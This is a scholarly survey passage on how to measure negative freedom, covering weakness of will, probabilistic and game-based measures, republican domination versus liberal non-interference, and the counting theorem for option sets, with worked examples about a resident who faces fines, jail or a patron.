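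The probability can be conditional on an attempt, as Carter and Shnayderman have it, or on an intention, and the choice matters here. If attempting to work on an essay means sitting down and opening a notebook, Willy's attempts may succeed about as often as Regina's. His trouble usually comes earlier, between deciding and starting. A probability conditional on intention captures this, but it misses Schmidt's case of the device in the brain. A person who can't form the intention might well succeed if she had it, so her grade could be high for an option she can never use.

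A different objection is that weak will removes combinations of acts instead of making single acts less likely. Suppose a woman has time for two of three activities, *x*, *y* and *z*, and their order matters. She has six options: (*x*, *y*), (*y*, *x*), (*x*, *z*), (*z*, *x*), (*y*, *z*) and (*z*, *y*). She thinks she ought to do *x* and *y*, but *z* tempts her. If resisting *z* both times takes more willpower than she has, (*x*, *y*) and (*y*, *x*) are closed to her, though she can still do each activity in one of the four remaining options. On this view, Willy is less free than Regina because he has less willpower, which rules out more combinations, so grades are unnecessary.

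Cote replies that this explanation requires willpower to be a limited resource that people use up. The idea comes from experiments on "ego depletion". In the best-known one, published in 1998 by Roy Baumeister, Mark Muraven and their colleagues, people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on a frustrating puzzle. A rival theory attributes weak will to attention, which narrows under mental strain to whatever is most noticeable. Cote cites an experiment in which dieters who had just done a demanding task drank twice as much milkshake in a room full of tempting food as in one with scales and dieting books on display. If that theory is right, resisting temptation is a skill that affects how likely people are to succeed, and they have no fixed supply of willpower to use up. Cote adds that even the depletion experiments suggest only that people become less likely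 to resist, not unable to.

The depletion findings have not replicated well. In 2016, Martin Hagger and colleagues reported a test in 23 laboratories that found an effect close to zero, and in 2021 Kathleen Vohs and colleagues reported much the same result from 36 laboratories. Neither project repeated the radish experiment, but their results make it risky to base a theory of freedom on a limited supply of willpower. The results weaken Cote's proposal less, because it requires only that some people carry out their intentions less reliably than others.

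The objection is still useful in one respect, because resisting temptation once might make it harder for a particular person to resist again. Graded sets can represent this if each grade applies to a whole course of action. Suppose the woman has a 30% chance of completing each of (*x*, *y*) and (*y*, *x*) if she intends to, and is certain to complete any of the other four pairs. Her total is 4.6, between the six options of someone with perfect self-control and the four she has according to the objection. The 30% can't be calculated from her chances of doing each thing alone. If those were 90% each, multiplying them would give 81%, which is right only if doing one doesn't affect her chance of doing the other.

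A defender of the two-valued view might say that someone who isn't certain to succeed is free only to try. Willy and Regina would then be equally free, since both can try to work. Cote answers that nobody is ever certain to succeed at anything, so everyone would be free only to try, and people can try to do anything, even fly to one of Jupiter's moons by flapping their arms. This is a strong reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't refute Schmidt, who asks only for a high enough probability.

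### When the chances depend on several people

So far, *q* has been given. Braham (2004), in *Freedom, Power, and Success*, observes that Carter's measure also takes its probabilities as given. Braham instead derives them from a game, which in the mathematical sense is a list of what each person can do and a rule that determines the outcome from everyone's choices. The probability that an agent will be free to act then depends on that rule and on how likely the others are to choose something that doesn't oppose her.

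Braham uses the example that Schmidt borrowed, with its three potential obstructors, to argue that freedom depends on groups. An agent is free to do something if she belongs to a coalition whose choices together guarantee that she can do it. Her degree of specific freedom is the probability that she belongs to such a coalition. Braham identifies this probability with a conditional form of "success", a term from the study of voting power. A voter succeeds if the decision goes the way she voted. As in the resident's case, the condition matters because without it a person could score highly by never attempting anything that others would oppose.

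Suppose three police officers are on duty and it takes two of them to make an arrest. The resident can publish and then go about her day as long as at least two leave her alone. If she publishes a pamphlet, each officer has an 80% chance of leaving her alone. If they decide independently, the chance that all three leave her alone is 0.512 and the chance that exactly two do is 0.384, for a total of 0.896. Her expected number of courses is 5 + 3 × 0.896, or about 7.7. If all three instead follow the sergeant's lead, they either all leave her alone or all move in, so the chance that they leave her alone is 0.8 and the expected number is 7.4. Each officer is equally lenient in both cases, so estimating *q* by interviewing them one at a time would miss the difference.

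Unlike Cote, Braham counts only obstacles that other people create. He excludes the mountaineer stuck in a crevasse and anyone held back by a phobia or depression, so Willy would not score lower for his weak will. Braham also measures one specific freedom at a time, whereas Cote adds up grades over a whole option set. The two approaches are compatible when the obstacle is the police, because a probability derived from a game can serve as the grade of a course of action.

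Rommeswinkel (2021), in *Measuring Freedom in Games*, also starts from games but measures the mutual information between people's strategies and the outcomes, which is how much knowing what they chose would tell one about what happens. If the police locked everyone up at breakfast regardless of their plans, the measure would be zero, as it should be. But mutual information also depends on how often people choose each strategy. If the resident followed the same routine every day, knowing her choice would add nothing to what an observer could already predict, and her score would be zero even with all eight courses open. To keep her habits from affecting the result, one would have to calculate it for all the strategies she could choose, not only those she usually chooses.

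## Power that is held but not used

Suppose a patron in the resident's town has enough hired men to stop anyone there from doing anything, and no court would punish him for it. He likes the resident and has never interfered with her. Pettit and Skinner, the best-known defenders of the *republican* theory of freedom, would still say she is unfree. They draw on a tradition that runs from Machiavelli to Madison and includes Algernon Sidney, who held that someone "who serves the best and gentlest man in the world" is as much a slave as someone who serves the worst.

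If a kindly master lets his slave do as she likes, nobody interferes with her, so she seems to be free on any theory that equates freedom with non-interference. Pettit and Skinner find this absurd, because she does everything with his permission, which he could withdraw at any time. They conclude that freedom is the absence of domination. *Does collective unfreedom matter?* quotes Pettit's 2012 definition, on which B dominates A in a choice to the extent that B has a power of interfering in it that A does not control. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit still holds that a slave is unfree however much latitude the master gives.

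A friend who can drop in on the resident also has some power over her, but the resident controls that power and has no comparable control over the patron's. She can keep the door shut, tell the friend to leave, or call the police if the friend lets herself in while the resident is away.

Moen (2024), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, describes Pettit's extension of the argument about the contented slave. Pettit argues that if a slave can't free herself by wanting less, she also can't free herself by charming her master into allowing more, which he calls "liberation by ingratiation".

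### What flattery costs

Carter and Kramer reply that domination does reduce negative freedom, and that a proper count of someone's options will show it. Suppose the patron tolerates the resident's pamphlet only if she spends the afternoon at his house, flattering him. If she published and then set off for work, his men would turn her back. She publishes, flatters him and visits her family in the evening, so nobody physically stops her. But she is not free to both publish and work, which rules out PWV and PW and leaves six of the eight courses.

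Carter and Shnayderman argue that people who curry favour with the powerful, or take care not to annoy them, have fewer combinations of actions open to them, because if they stopped, they would lose many later opportunities.

On this account, flattery helps the resident but doesn't free her. She would have four courses of action if the patron prevented her from publishing, six if he demanded an afternoon of flattery, and eight if he had no power over her. Pettit could object that she still gains some freedom by ingratiating herself. How much freedom she still lacks also depends on what the patron asks for. If he wanted only a nod as she passed his window, all eight courses would stay open, and only a much longer list would show that she couldn't publish without nodding. A republican would say that her need for his permission is what matters, however easy it is to get.

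Carter and Kramer also argue that people in someone's power are usually more likely to meet interference if they try to act. A patron who asks for nothing today may be in a worse mood tomorrow, or may die and leave his men to a less friendly heir. This risk lowers their expected number of courses of action, as uncertain policing does. Carter and Kramer think it also explains why such people live in fear, so freedom need not be redefined as the absence of domination to account for that fear.

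### A patron who almost never interferes

The reply is hardest to defend when the patron is very kind. Suppose he asks for no flattery, and there is only a 1% chance that he would stop the resident if she tried to publish. The four courses without publishing are certain to be open to her, and the other four are each open with a probability of 0.99, so the expected number of open courses is 4 + 4 × 0.99 = 7.96 out of 8. Republicans say that this figure leaves out almost all of her unfreedom. Skinner wrote in 2008 that a master's arbitrary power takes away liberty by itself, whatever the probability that he will use it.

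The defenders of negative freedom, whom both sides call liberals, say that 7.96 is right. Carter and Shnayderman report their reply that if interference really were so unlikely, the person would not live in precariousness and constant fear, and there would be no reason to call her unfree. Liberals also stress how strange a master would have to be to fit the description. He must be extremely unlikely ever to interfere, whatever the slave does, and equally unlikely to sell her or give her away. He must also have arranged for her to go free if he dies first, yet refuse to free her while he lives. Liberals accept that the slave of such a master could be virtually as free as anyone else.

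A 1% chance on one day is some way from that. If the patron decided afresh each morning, the resident would have less than a 3% chance of being able to publish every day for a year. Counting courses of action over a longer period therefore captures much of what worries republicans, but not all of it. Imagine a second resident in a town with no patron, where there is a 1% chance that a thug will block her way to the printer's and go to prison for it. Her expected number of courses is also 7.96. Republicans think that only the first resident lives at another person's mercy, and adjusting the probabilities can't capture that difference, because they are the same for both residents.

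*Does collective unfreedom matter?* uses an example of Cohen's to show that domination doesn't require a master. Ten people are in a locked room with a key that any of them could use, but the door will let only one person out before it shuts for good. Nobody wants to leave. Each person is free to go, just as each would be if the door let everyone out in turn, yet most people would say there is less freedom when only one can leave. The article attributes this difference to each prisoner's power to lock in the other nine.

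Goldwater's *Freedom and Actual Interference* (2020) argues that Carter and Kramer should never have accepted that a master might not interfere. A prison wall interferes with a prisoner even when he sits still, because it limits what he could do. Goldwater argues that slavery works the same way, so a slave's master always interferes, just as a prisoner's cell does. But the wall would stop any prisoner who tried to walk out, while the patron would let the resident publish 99 times in 100. The argument is stronger for slavery as a legal institution, since courts and constables would stop a slave from doing many things that her own master might not mind.

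### If interference has to be impossible

Pettit wrote in 1997 that improbable interference can still be *accessible* to the person with the power, and that its accessibility is what matters. Critics answered that nobody is free by this standard. Kramer pointed out that a society can make it less likely that some person or group will acquire arbitrary power, but cannot rule it out. Even in a well-run republic, a faction might seize the state and do what it liked with everyone. Thomas Simpson added that some group of people could always stop any given individual by acting together.

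Pettit can explain why some everyday dangers don't amount to domination by appealing to *impunity*. A stranger with a kitchen knife could stab the resident on her way to the printer's, but the stranger doesn't dominate her, because the law punishes stabbing. The patron dominates her because he would get away with interfering with her.

This distinction is natural, but it depends on what impunity means. Carter and Shnayderman note that if it meant only that an attacker goes unpunished, the stranger would also be a source of unfreedom, since any crime might go unsolved. They therefore take Pettit to mean that someone has impunity only if he faces no possibility of punishment. On that reading the stranger doesn't dominate the resident, but the patron may not either, because a brave judge might conceivably convict him.

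Pettit's 2012 account is less strict. As Moen explains, it requires punishment to be likely enough that people have no good reason to be anxious. Pettit admits this is vague and thinks only intuition, informed by the context, can settle how much protection is enough. Some republicans now discuss probability openly. In *Being Free, Feeling Free*, Laborde describes unfreedom as subjection to a *risk* of arbitrary interference and tries to clarify what role judgements of probability should play in the theory.

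Once republicans allow this, they disagree with liberals about which probability matters, not simply about possibility versus probability. Liberals ask how likely the patron is to stop the resident if she publishes, and republicans ask how likely he is to be punished if he does. The two probabilities are connected, since people who expect punishment interfere less, but a kind patron above the law would be unlikely to interfere and unlikely to be punished if he did.

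### Freedom as independence

In 2016, Christian List and Laura Valentini tried to combine the better part of each theory. Republicans say that interference doesn't make people unfree if they control it in the right way, so a prisoner jailed under a law that the people control is not unfree. List and Valentini thought this plainly contradicted how people use the word. They also held that any constraint that needs a justification should count against freedom, and imprisonment needs one even when a good one exists. But they agreed with republicans that a person with a kindly master is still unfree. On their view, which they called *freedom as independence*, a person is free to do something only if nobody would stop her, whether as things are or in "nearby" possible situations where other people wanted something different.

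Carter and Shnayderman object that without a condition about impunity, this makes everyone as unfree as a slave. List and Valentini describe a slave who can take a nap only because his master happens to approve. Carter and Shnayderman rewrite the passage, replacing the slave with Mark, an ordinary husband, and the master with Mark's wife, who could easily stab him as he falls asleep. Only her own decision stops her. She is very unlikely to do it, but the possible situation in which she does is no more remote than the one in which the kindly master forbids the nap. So if the slave is unfree to take a nap, Mark is too.

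Worse, it follows that Mark is no freer than a man whose wife is about to stab him, because neither has any freedom left. On the liberal view, Mark is far freer than the man in danger and, other things being equal, slightly less free than he would be if nobody could get a knife.

List and Valentini might answer that the law permits a master to interfere with his slave but doesn't permit Mark's wife to stab him. Carter and Shnayderman reply that her power to stab him also needs justification, which was List and Valentini's own test. Besides, the law permits many small obstructions, such as Mark's wife getting into the bathroom before him or his neighbour mowing the lawn when he wants to sleep.

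Carter and Shnayderman also discuss List and Valentini's example of Joe, who is affected by the USA Patriot Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers. Joe is a white Christian who lives with his family in rural South Dakota and works for an insurance company. Carter and Shnayderman compare him with Musa, a devout Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. If only the possibility of interference matters, the Act reduces both men's freedom equally. On the liberal view, Musa loses much more, because the government is more likely to use its powers against him. This is a serious difficulty for any theory that leaves out probability, since people who complain about such laws often complain about this inequality.

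### Scope and robustness

Moen argues that freedom as independence fails because it tries to avoid a trade-off between scope and robustness. The *scope* of a conception of freedom is the range of interference that it counts as making people unfree. Its *robustness* is the range of possible situations, differing in what other people want, in which a person must be safe from that interference. Protecting the resident from her patron requires someone who is ready to stop him. If every kind of prevention takes away freedom, this protection takes away some of his. A theory that demands more robustness must therefore narrow its scope by excluding some interference.

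| Conception | Interference that makes people unfree | Protection required | Can several people have it at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure negative freedom | All prevention by others | None, if nobody would in fact prevent the act | Yes |
| Republican freedom | Only interference they don't control | Against interference with impunity, to a vague extent | Perhaps |
| Freedom as independence | All prevention by others | In nearby possible situations too | No |

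The last column lists Moen's verdicts. He sets aside the case of a dictator whom no one else can resist, and who could be the only person with full scope and full robustness.

Moen's argument shows that two people can't both be protected in everything they might do, since one might want to obstruct the other. It is less conclusive about single acts. If guards keep the patron away from the printer's, he is unfree to lock it, but he may still be free to take a nap. Robust freedom is impossible even for a nap because, as Kramer argued, no guard is perfectly reliable.

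### Possibilities that people can ignore

In *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action*, Ingham and Lovett (2019) offer republicans a way to set aside remote possibilities without counting probabilities. They consider the different preferences a powerful person might have, which they call his *types*. He will intervene to stop an act if *v*, how much he values stopping it, is greater than *c*, how much he would lose by stopping it. They say that he dominates someone unless every type that would lead him to intervene is *ignorable*.

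A power-holder's possible types are ignorable if making it common knowledge that he isn't one of them would make no significant practical difference. Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. One example is a pair of roommates. Either could hold the other captive, but would go to prison for it, so *c* is very high and only a deranged type would do it. If it became common knowledge that neither roommate was deranged, they would carry on as before. By contrast, a slave owner who wants to interfere with his slave need only walk across a hot lawn and give his foreman an order. If it became common knowledge that he would never bother, his slave could stop trying to please him. His interfering types are therefore not ignorable, even if he is too kind or too lazy to be one of them.

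The test gives different results for the two residents whose expected number of courses is 7.96. If everyone learned that the patron would never interfere, the resident might stop making the weekly visits meant to keep them on good terms. In the other town, people already act as if nobody would risk prison to block the way to the printer's, so learning that this is true might change nothing.

Ingham and Lovett also use the model to answer Simpson's point about groups. Suppose two strangers could stop the resident only by acting together. If neither expects the other to act, neither will, even if both want to stop her. They then lack the ability to stop her, although it is possible that both will step forward at once. Simpson's example is an Indian village where a Dalit, a member of a group once called Untouchable, draws water from a well that upper-caste villagers use. He can fight off one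 attacker but not several. On Ingham and Lovett's account, he is free of domination if the villagers all believe that the others have given up the caste rule, even if each has privately gone back to it. If they all expect the others to enforce the rule, they dominate him, even on a day when none of the villagers at the well would enforce it.

Jafarov and Huseynli (2022) make two objections in *Republican freedom, domination, and ignorability*. One concerns Ingham and Lovett's example of a wife whose husband has the legal power to keep her from taking a job. She is certain that he would never use this power, but employers don't know this, so they don't try to hire her. Ingham and Lovett conclude that he dominates her, and that the probability of his interfering doesn't determine whether he does. Jafarov and Huseynli reply that the employers also stand in her way, so somebody is likely to keep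 her from working even if there is no chance that her husband will.

They anticipate the reply that the employers refuse her because of her husband's legal power, so there is only one constraint. They say that the probability estimate must then include the employers. This seems right, and a list of her courses of action would show the loss, because every course that includes a job depends on someone hiring her. But the objection defeats the example more clearly than it defeats the test. When the resident visits her patron every week, though he wouldn't mind if she stopped, nobody else changes their behaviour, and the chance that anyone will stop her from publishing is still only 1%. Ingham and Lovett can say that he dominates her, while a liberal would say that she merely feels less free than she is.

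Jafarov and Huseynli's other objection is harder to answer. They imagine a society where husbands may lock up their wives, and a woman there who is terminally ill and so depressed that she doesn't care whether she can go out. Nobody else cares either. If it became common knowledge that her gentle husband would never lock her in, nothing would change, so Ingham and Lovett's test counts his interfering types as ignorable. Yet he can still lock her in whenever he likes, which is what republicans mean by domination. A republican might protest that such cases are rare, but Jafarov and Huseynli reply that one conceivable case is enough to refute a definition. The example also brings back the problem of the contented slave, since the test implies that the woman escapes domination by ceasing to care. Ingham and Lovett could ask instead what would change for an ordinary person in her position, but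 they would then need to say which of her circumstances to replace with ordinary ones.

### What each side has to accept

Republican theorists have since disagreed about whether to assess choices. In *Freedom in the well-ordered republic* (2025), Pettit complains that Lovett treats freedom too exclusively as a property of choices and leaves out the older idea of a free *person*. Lovett answers in *The freedom of choice and persons in republican theory* (2025) that the language of choice is better for most purposes other than rhetorical presentation. If Pettit is right, we can't tell from the resident's 7.96 courses whether she is free, because her freedom depends on her standing in relation to the patron.

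Moen doubts that the difference matters in practice. *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality* (2023) argues that the institutions Pettit recommends also promote negative freedom, because they reduce interference overall. Moen's book *The Republican Dilemma* goes further, arguing that republicans must either give the same advice as liberals or adopt an ideal unsuited to a modern society whose members have different values. Cass's *Introduction* (2025) to a symposium on the book suggests a way to resist the claim that the advice is the same. *Reaffirming the republican dilemma* (September 2025) defends Moen's main arguments against four commentators.

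Liberals and republicans would give the same advice in most cases. Both would want courts that could punish the patron, since he may not stay kind. But suppose the only way to end his power were to set up a police patrol, answerable to the townspeople, whose checks had a 5% chance of making the resident too late for work on any day she published. PWV and PW would each have a probability of 0.95, and her expected number of courses would fall from 7.96 to 7.9. If these figures were expected to last, a liberal who cared only about her overall freedom would have to leave the patron in charge. A republican could support the patrol, but would have to say that being kept from work by the police takes away none of her freedom, or that it takes away less than the patron's unused power did.

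Liberals must also accept, as Carter does, that the link between slavery and unfreedom is a matter of fact, not of definition. Republicans can say that every slave is unfree without asking about the master's character, but they have to say how much protection makes a person free. So far they have said only that it depends on the context.

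## Comparing how much freedom is left

Saying that the resident is less free with five courses of action than with eight assumes that the number of courses measures her freedom. The best-known argument for this assumption comes from Pattanaik and Xu (1990), two economists who thought its conclusion naive. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* proposes three plausible axioms for ranking option sets by how much freedom they offer, and proves that anyone who accepts all three has to rank the sets by "simply counting" the options.

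### The counting theorem

Write A ≽ B if set A offers at least as much freedom of choice as set B, A ≻ B if it offers more, and A ~ B if they offer the same amount. The axioms are:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. A person with only one option has no choice, whatever the option is.
- *Simple expansion monotonicity*: {x, y} ≻ {x} if x and y are different. Two options offer more freedom than one.
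- *Independence*: if x belongs to neither A nor B, then A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Giving two people the same new option doesn't change which of them is freer.

If the ranking is also transitive, these axioms imply that A ≽ B if and only if A has at least as many options as B. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a review of this literature, gives a full proof by induction, but a shorter argument shows why no other rule meets these conditions.

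For two of the resident's courses, PW and "V only", the first axiom gives {PW} ~ {V only}. By the third, the two sets stay equal if we add "none" to both, then "W only" to both, and so on. Exchanging one option for another therefore never changes how much freedom a set offers. A series of exchanges can turn any set of five options into any other, so all sets of five offer equal freedom. To compare five with six, we start from {PW, V only} ≻ {PW}, which follows from the second axiom, and add the same four options to both sides. The set of six still offers more freedom than the set of five. The same reasoning works for any other numbers.

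The axioms don't specify what counts as an option, and the result depends on it. If the options are single acts, the resident has three (publish, work and visit) both with and without the threat of jail, so the rule implies that the threat does not reduce her freedom. If they are courses of action, she has eight without the threat and five with it. The axioms make sense only for options that exclude one another, as courses of action do, so it is a mistake to count single acts.

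The resident has six courses of action under the fine, five under the threat of jail and four under physical prevention, so the rule ranks the fine as leaving the most freedom and prevention the least. The theorem is hardly needed here, because every course open under prevention is also open under the threat of jail, and every course open under the threat of jail is also open under the fine. Anyone who agrees that taking options away never makes a person freer will accept this order, though perhaps with ties.

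Counting matters more when neither set of options contains the other. The resident has five courses open to her whether the police jail everyone who has published or everyone who has not, but only "P only" and "none" are open in both cases. The rule therefore implies that enforced silence and enforced speech restrict her equally. That may be right, but it follows only because the first and third axioms already rule out any difference between options.

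### Four formulas

The theorem also ignores why an option is missing. *Ranking Sets of Objects* gives the example of someone who can't become a football player. One could argue that he loses more freedom if the state bars him because he is black than if a physical handicap prevents him from playing, but the remaining careers are the same in both cases.

Steiner's measure does distinguish these cases. Let F be the number of courses open to a person and U the number that other people have closed to her. Steiner measures her freedom by F/(F + U), which ranges from 0 to 1. Kramer squares the numerator because he thinks what people can do should count for more than what others prevent them from doing. Cote observes that Steiner gives only two reasons for his ratio, that a person is freer the more things she can do and freer the fewer things others prevent her from doing. Many other formulas are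 consistent with both, including F − U and F/(1 + U).

| Constraint | F | U | F/(F + U) | F²/(F + U) | F − U | F/(1 + U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Fine | 6 | 2 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Jail | 5 | 3 | 0.625 | 3.125 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Prevention | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |

All four formulas rank the constraints in the same order because F and U add up to eight in every row, so each course removed from F is added to U. The rankings can differ only if that total varies between rows, as happens when natural causes have closed some courses.

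Suppose the police also threaten the resident's neighbour with jail if she publishes, and a rockfall has blocked the road to her family. The four courses that include a visit are impossible for her, but on Kramer's view nobody has made her unfree to take them. Of the other four, the police close PW and leave "P only", "W only" and "none". She therefore has F = 3 and U = 1, while the resident has F = 5 and U = 3.

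| Formula | Resident | Neighbour | Who is freer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/(F + U) | 0.625 | 0.75 | Neighbour |
| F²/(F + U) | 3.125 | 2.25 | Resident |
| F − U | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| F/(1 + U) | 1.25 | 1.5 | Neighbour |

The resident can do everything that her neighbour can do, and can also visit her family, so it is very hard to believe that the neighbour is freer. Steiner could reply that nobody put the rocks there, so the neighbour is still free to take the road. By his classification she then has F = 5 and U = 3, like the resident, and the two women are equally free. This avoids the conclusion that the neighbour is freer, but only for people who already accept that she is free to visit a family she can't reach.

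Kramer's formula gives the expected answer here, but not if an illness leaves the resident with the strength for any two of her three activities but not for all three. The police had already closed PWV to her. Now she couldn't complete it even if they left her alone, so U falls from 3 to 2 while F stays at 5. Kramer's measure rises from 3.125 to about 3.57, and the results of the other three formulas rise too. Huseynli's injured prisoner became freer in the same way. Any formula that subtracts something for each course that others close will have this problem if courses stop counting towards U when they become impossible for natural reasons.

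Counting F alone avoids this problem, but it implies that a woman who can't walk more than 100 metres because others assault her is no less free than one who can't because of a disability. Kramer and Steiner both think this misses something important about being constrained by other people. It seems best to report F and U separately, since combining them in one number creates most of the difficulties.

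The formulas also conflict with Pattanaik and Xu's first axiom, by which people who have no choice are equally free. If snow traps one resident at home and a neighbour locks another in, each has F = 1, but by Kramer's classification the first has U = 0 and the second has U = 7. Steiner's ratio and Kramer's formula both give the first resident a score of 1 and the second 0.125. Steiner's ratio also gives 1 to someone with all eight courses. Cote thinks the axiom is beyond serious doubt and that the conflict counts against including U. Carter would say that the axiom concerns *freedom of choice*, which depends only on what a person can do, whereas the formulas measure freedom, which also depends on what others prevent her from doing.

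### An order or an amount

The table is a reliable guide only to the order of its rows, because the relative sizes of the losses depend on the formula. On Steiner's ratio, the threat of jail reduces the resident's freedom by 0.375 and prevention reduces it by 0.5, so the threat seems to take away 75% as much freedom as prevention does. The proportion is 81% on Kramer's formula and 94% on F/(1 + U).

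Cote argues that these percentages mean nothing without a further assumption. Steiner's two reasons support an order at most, and they are equally compatible with any transformation of his ratio that keeps that order. Squaring the ratio, for example, would change the gaps between the rows but keep them in the same order.

Carter believes that the ratio gives amounts as well, because he measures available action by its extent in space and time, which comes in amounts. Cote replies with a comparison to income, which also comes in exact amounts. Even if people's welfare depended only on their income and always rose with it, someone who earns $20 wouldn't necessarily be twice as well off as someone who earns $10, because each extra dollar may do less good than the one before. Likewise, a second course of action may add much more freedom than an eighth. Carter could say that freedom *is* the ratio,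 as temperature is the average energy of molecules. Cote doubts this because "freedom" is a rather vague word for what people are able to do and become, not the name of a physical quantity.

It matters in practice whether the numbers are amounts, because averages depend on it.

Suppose the police in one town jail seven in ten publishers, while in another town everyone who publishes pays the fine. The expected number of courses is 5.9 under the threat of jail and 6 under the fine, so the fine looks slightly less restrictive. But the expected value of Kramer's measure is 4.59 under the threat and 4.5 under the fine, so on his scale the threat is less restrictive. The scales disagree here even though they rank the certain cases in the same order. Anyone who compares an uncertain constraint with a certain one therefore has to decide which scale, if either, measures amounts of freedom rather than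 only ranking them. Carter faces the same decision when he asks which society has the most freedom in total or how equally a society's members share it.

### Variety and quality

Pattanaik and Xu themselves raised the most familiar objection to counting, which is that the axioms ignore how similar options are. Under the first axiom, someone who can only take a blue car is as free as someone who can only take the train. If both can then also take a red car, the third axiom implies that they are still equally free, although one chooses between two cars and the other between a car and a train. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025), which adapts the counting rule to mechanisms (procedures in which several people's choices together determine the outcome), only partly answers the objection.

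Sen's objection concerns the quality of options. He argues that a person who already has several interesting ways to spend her life gains no freedom from the option of being beheaded at dawn. He also rejects the first axiom. Suppose he wants to walk home from the office. In one case he can only hop home on one leg, and in another he can only walk normally. He has one option in each case, but he thinks it absurd to say that he has as much effective freedom when he has to hop.

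One way to account for variety is to sort similar options into types and count the types, as Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000. The two cars then count as one. Under a more exact rule, a new option adds more freedom the less it resembles the most similar option already in the set. But Cote reports that Martin van Hees proved in 2004 that no transitive ranking can follow this rule when there are at least four possible options.

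Carter worries that judgements of similarity covertly introduce values, since people sort options by what matters to them. Cote suggests measuring the difference between two options by how likely people are to prefer either one to the other rather than be indifferent. By this measure, two cars of different colours differ less than a car and a train, because few travellers care about a car's colour and many care whether they drive or take the train. The measure uses facts about people's preferences but doesn't require anyone to say which option is better.

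To address the problem of quality, Jones and Sugden proposed in 1982 to consult the preferences that reasonable people might have in the agent's position. In a later version by Pattanaik and Xu, an option counts only if at least one of these preferences ranks it first. Being beheaded at dawn wouldn't count. Publishing and going to jail probably would, because a committed dissident could reasonably choose it. The resident would then still have five courses of action. If the penalty were death and nobody could reasonably choose to publish, she would have four, the same number as if she were physically prevented from publishing. This test applies Benn and Weinstein's idea of ineligibility to whole courses of action.

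The repair has the awkward consequence that adding an option can lower the count. If a shop sells a cheap coat that leaks and an expensive one that doesn't, somebody could reasonably put either first, so the count is two. If the shop adds a cheap coat that doesn't leak, nobody could reasonably choose either of the others, and the count falls to one. James Foster's version avoids this by counting every possible option, available or not, for which the set contains an alternative that is at least as good on every reasonable preference. Adding the new coat then raises the count from two to three. But a shop that sold only the new coat would also score three, and a shop that sold only the leaky one would score one, so Foster has to give up the first axiom.

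In *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025) propose a method that combines variety and quality. They describe each option by its scores on several dimensions of welfare, such as nourishment and mobility. They object to counting options because it ranks ten ways of walking to work above a choice between walking and cycling, though the second set is more diverse. Their method first drops any option that another option matches or beats on every dimension and beats on at least one. It then values the remaining options with a function that represents how much the individual cares about freedom. If the function is convex, the best options largely determine the result, and if it is concave, less valued options carry relatively more weight. At one extreme, only the best option matters.

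This is a sensible way to evaluate a social programme, but the result depends on what the individual values, so it can't show that a constraint reduces her freedom regardless of what she wants. We don't need any of these repairs to show that the threat of jail leaves the resident with less freedom. The five remaining courses all come from the original eight, so only a rule that can give a higher score after options are removed, like the one in the coat example, could imply that she has more freedom with five. Variety and quality affect how serious the loss is, and they matter most when the two sets contain different options.

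### How people compare menus

In *Freedom counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2025) investigated which rule people actually use. In March 2021 they surveyed 4,902 people in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about Mr. Green and Mr. Yellow, who are identical and each need a minor operation followed by four days in hospital. Their insurance plans offer different hospitals, which vary in staff quality and room comfort but not in the quality of the surgery.

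Each participant compared 15 pairs of menus, and each menu listed one to three hospitals. For every pair, they said which man had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and which man had the better plan, all things considered. The researchers then matched each participant's answers to the closest of 23 rules from the theoretical literature, allowing for some random mistakes.

When judging freedom, 68% of participants followed rules based mainly on the size of the menu, including 38% who simply counted the options. Only 11% followed rules based on the best hospital, and 3% on what people might reasonably prefer. The share using size-based rules ranged from 57% in Japan and China to 81% in Portugal. Participants disagreed much more about the overall quality of the plans. The largest group, 37%, followed rules based on the best hospital, and 16% followed size-based rules.

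Some individual comparisons bear on the philosophers' examples. When a menu of two similar hospitals gained a third, 73% said that the larger menu offered more freedom if the new hospital was much like the others, and 75% said so if it was clearly different, so variety made little difference. When the new hospital was terrible, rated 20% for staff and 30% for comfort, 55% still said that the larger menu offered more freedom. The first axiom had less support. Asked about two men with one hospital each, one clearly better than the other, 55% said that the men had the same freedom, but a large minority, 42%, sided with Sen and said that the man with the better hospital had more.

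Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether people value freedom for its own sake. They looked at cases where a participant thought one menu offered more freedom but its best hospital was no better than the other menu's best. In 48% of these cases, the participant judged the plan with more freedom to be better overall, and 85% of participants who met such a case made this judgment at least once. Of the participants who met a case where they thought the freer menu's best hospital was worse, a third still judged the plan with more freedom to be better overall.

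Some participants may have imagined that a longer list would include a hospital nearer home, but this can't easily explain why nearly half of those who faced the relevant choice preferred a plan that added only the terrible hospital. Still, the participants were judging other people's plans, with nothing at stake for themselves, and the menus were very short. The hospitals were also mutually exclusive from the start, so the answers don't show whether people confronted with a threat would count acts or courses of action. They do show that people commonly use the word "freedom" in a way that involves counting options, which makes counting harder to dismiss as an economist's simplification.

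### Whether the total matters

Dworkin and Will Kymlicka would say that the effort to compare overall freedom is misplaced, because only particular freedoms, such as those of speech, conscience and assembly, have value. Kymlicka argues that if the freedom to publish is important, that is reason enough to protect it, and saying that protecting it increases overall freedom adds nothing.

Even so, they can't ignore combinations. Cote points out that totalitarian governments often don't prevent particular utterances. Their subjects can criticize the government, but they can't do so and then carry on with their lives. A list of valuable freedoms that left out this combination would not protect speech against most of the ways governments restrict it.

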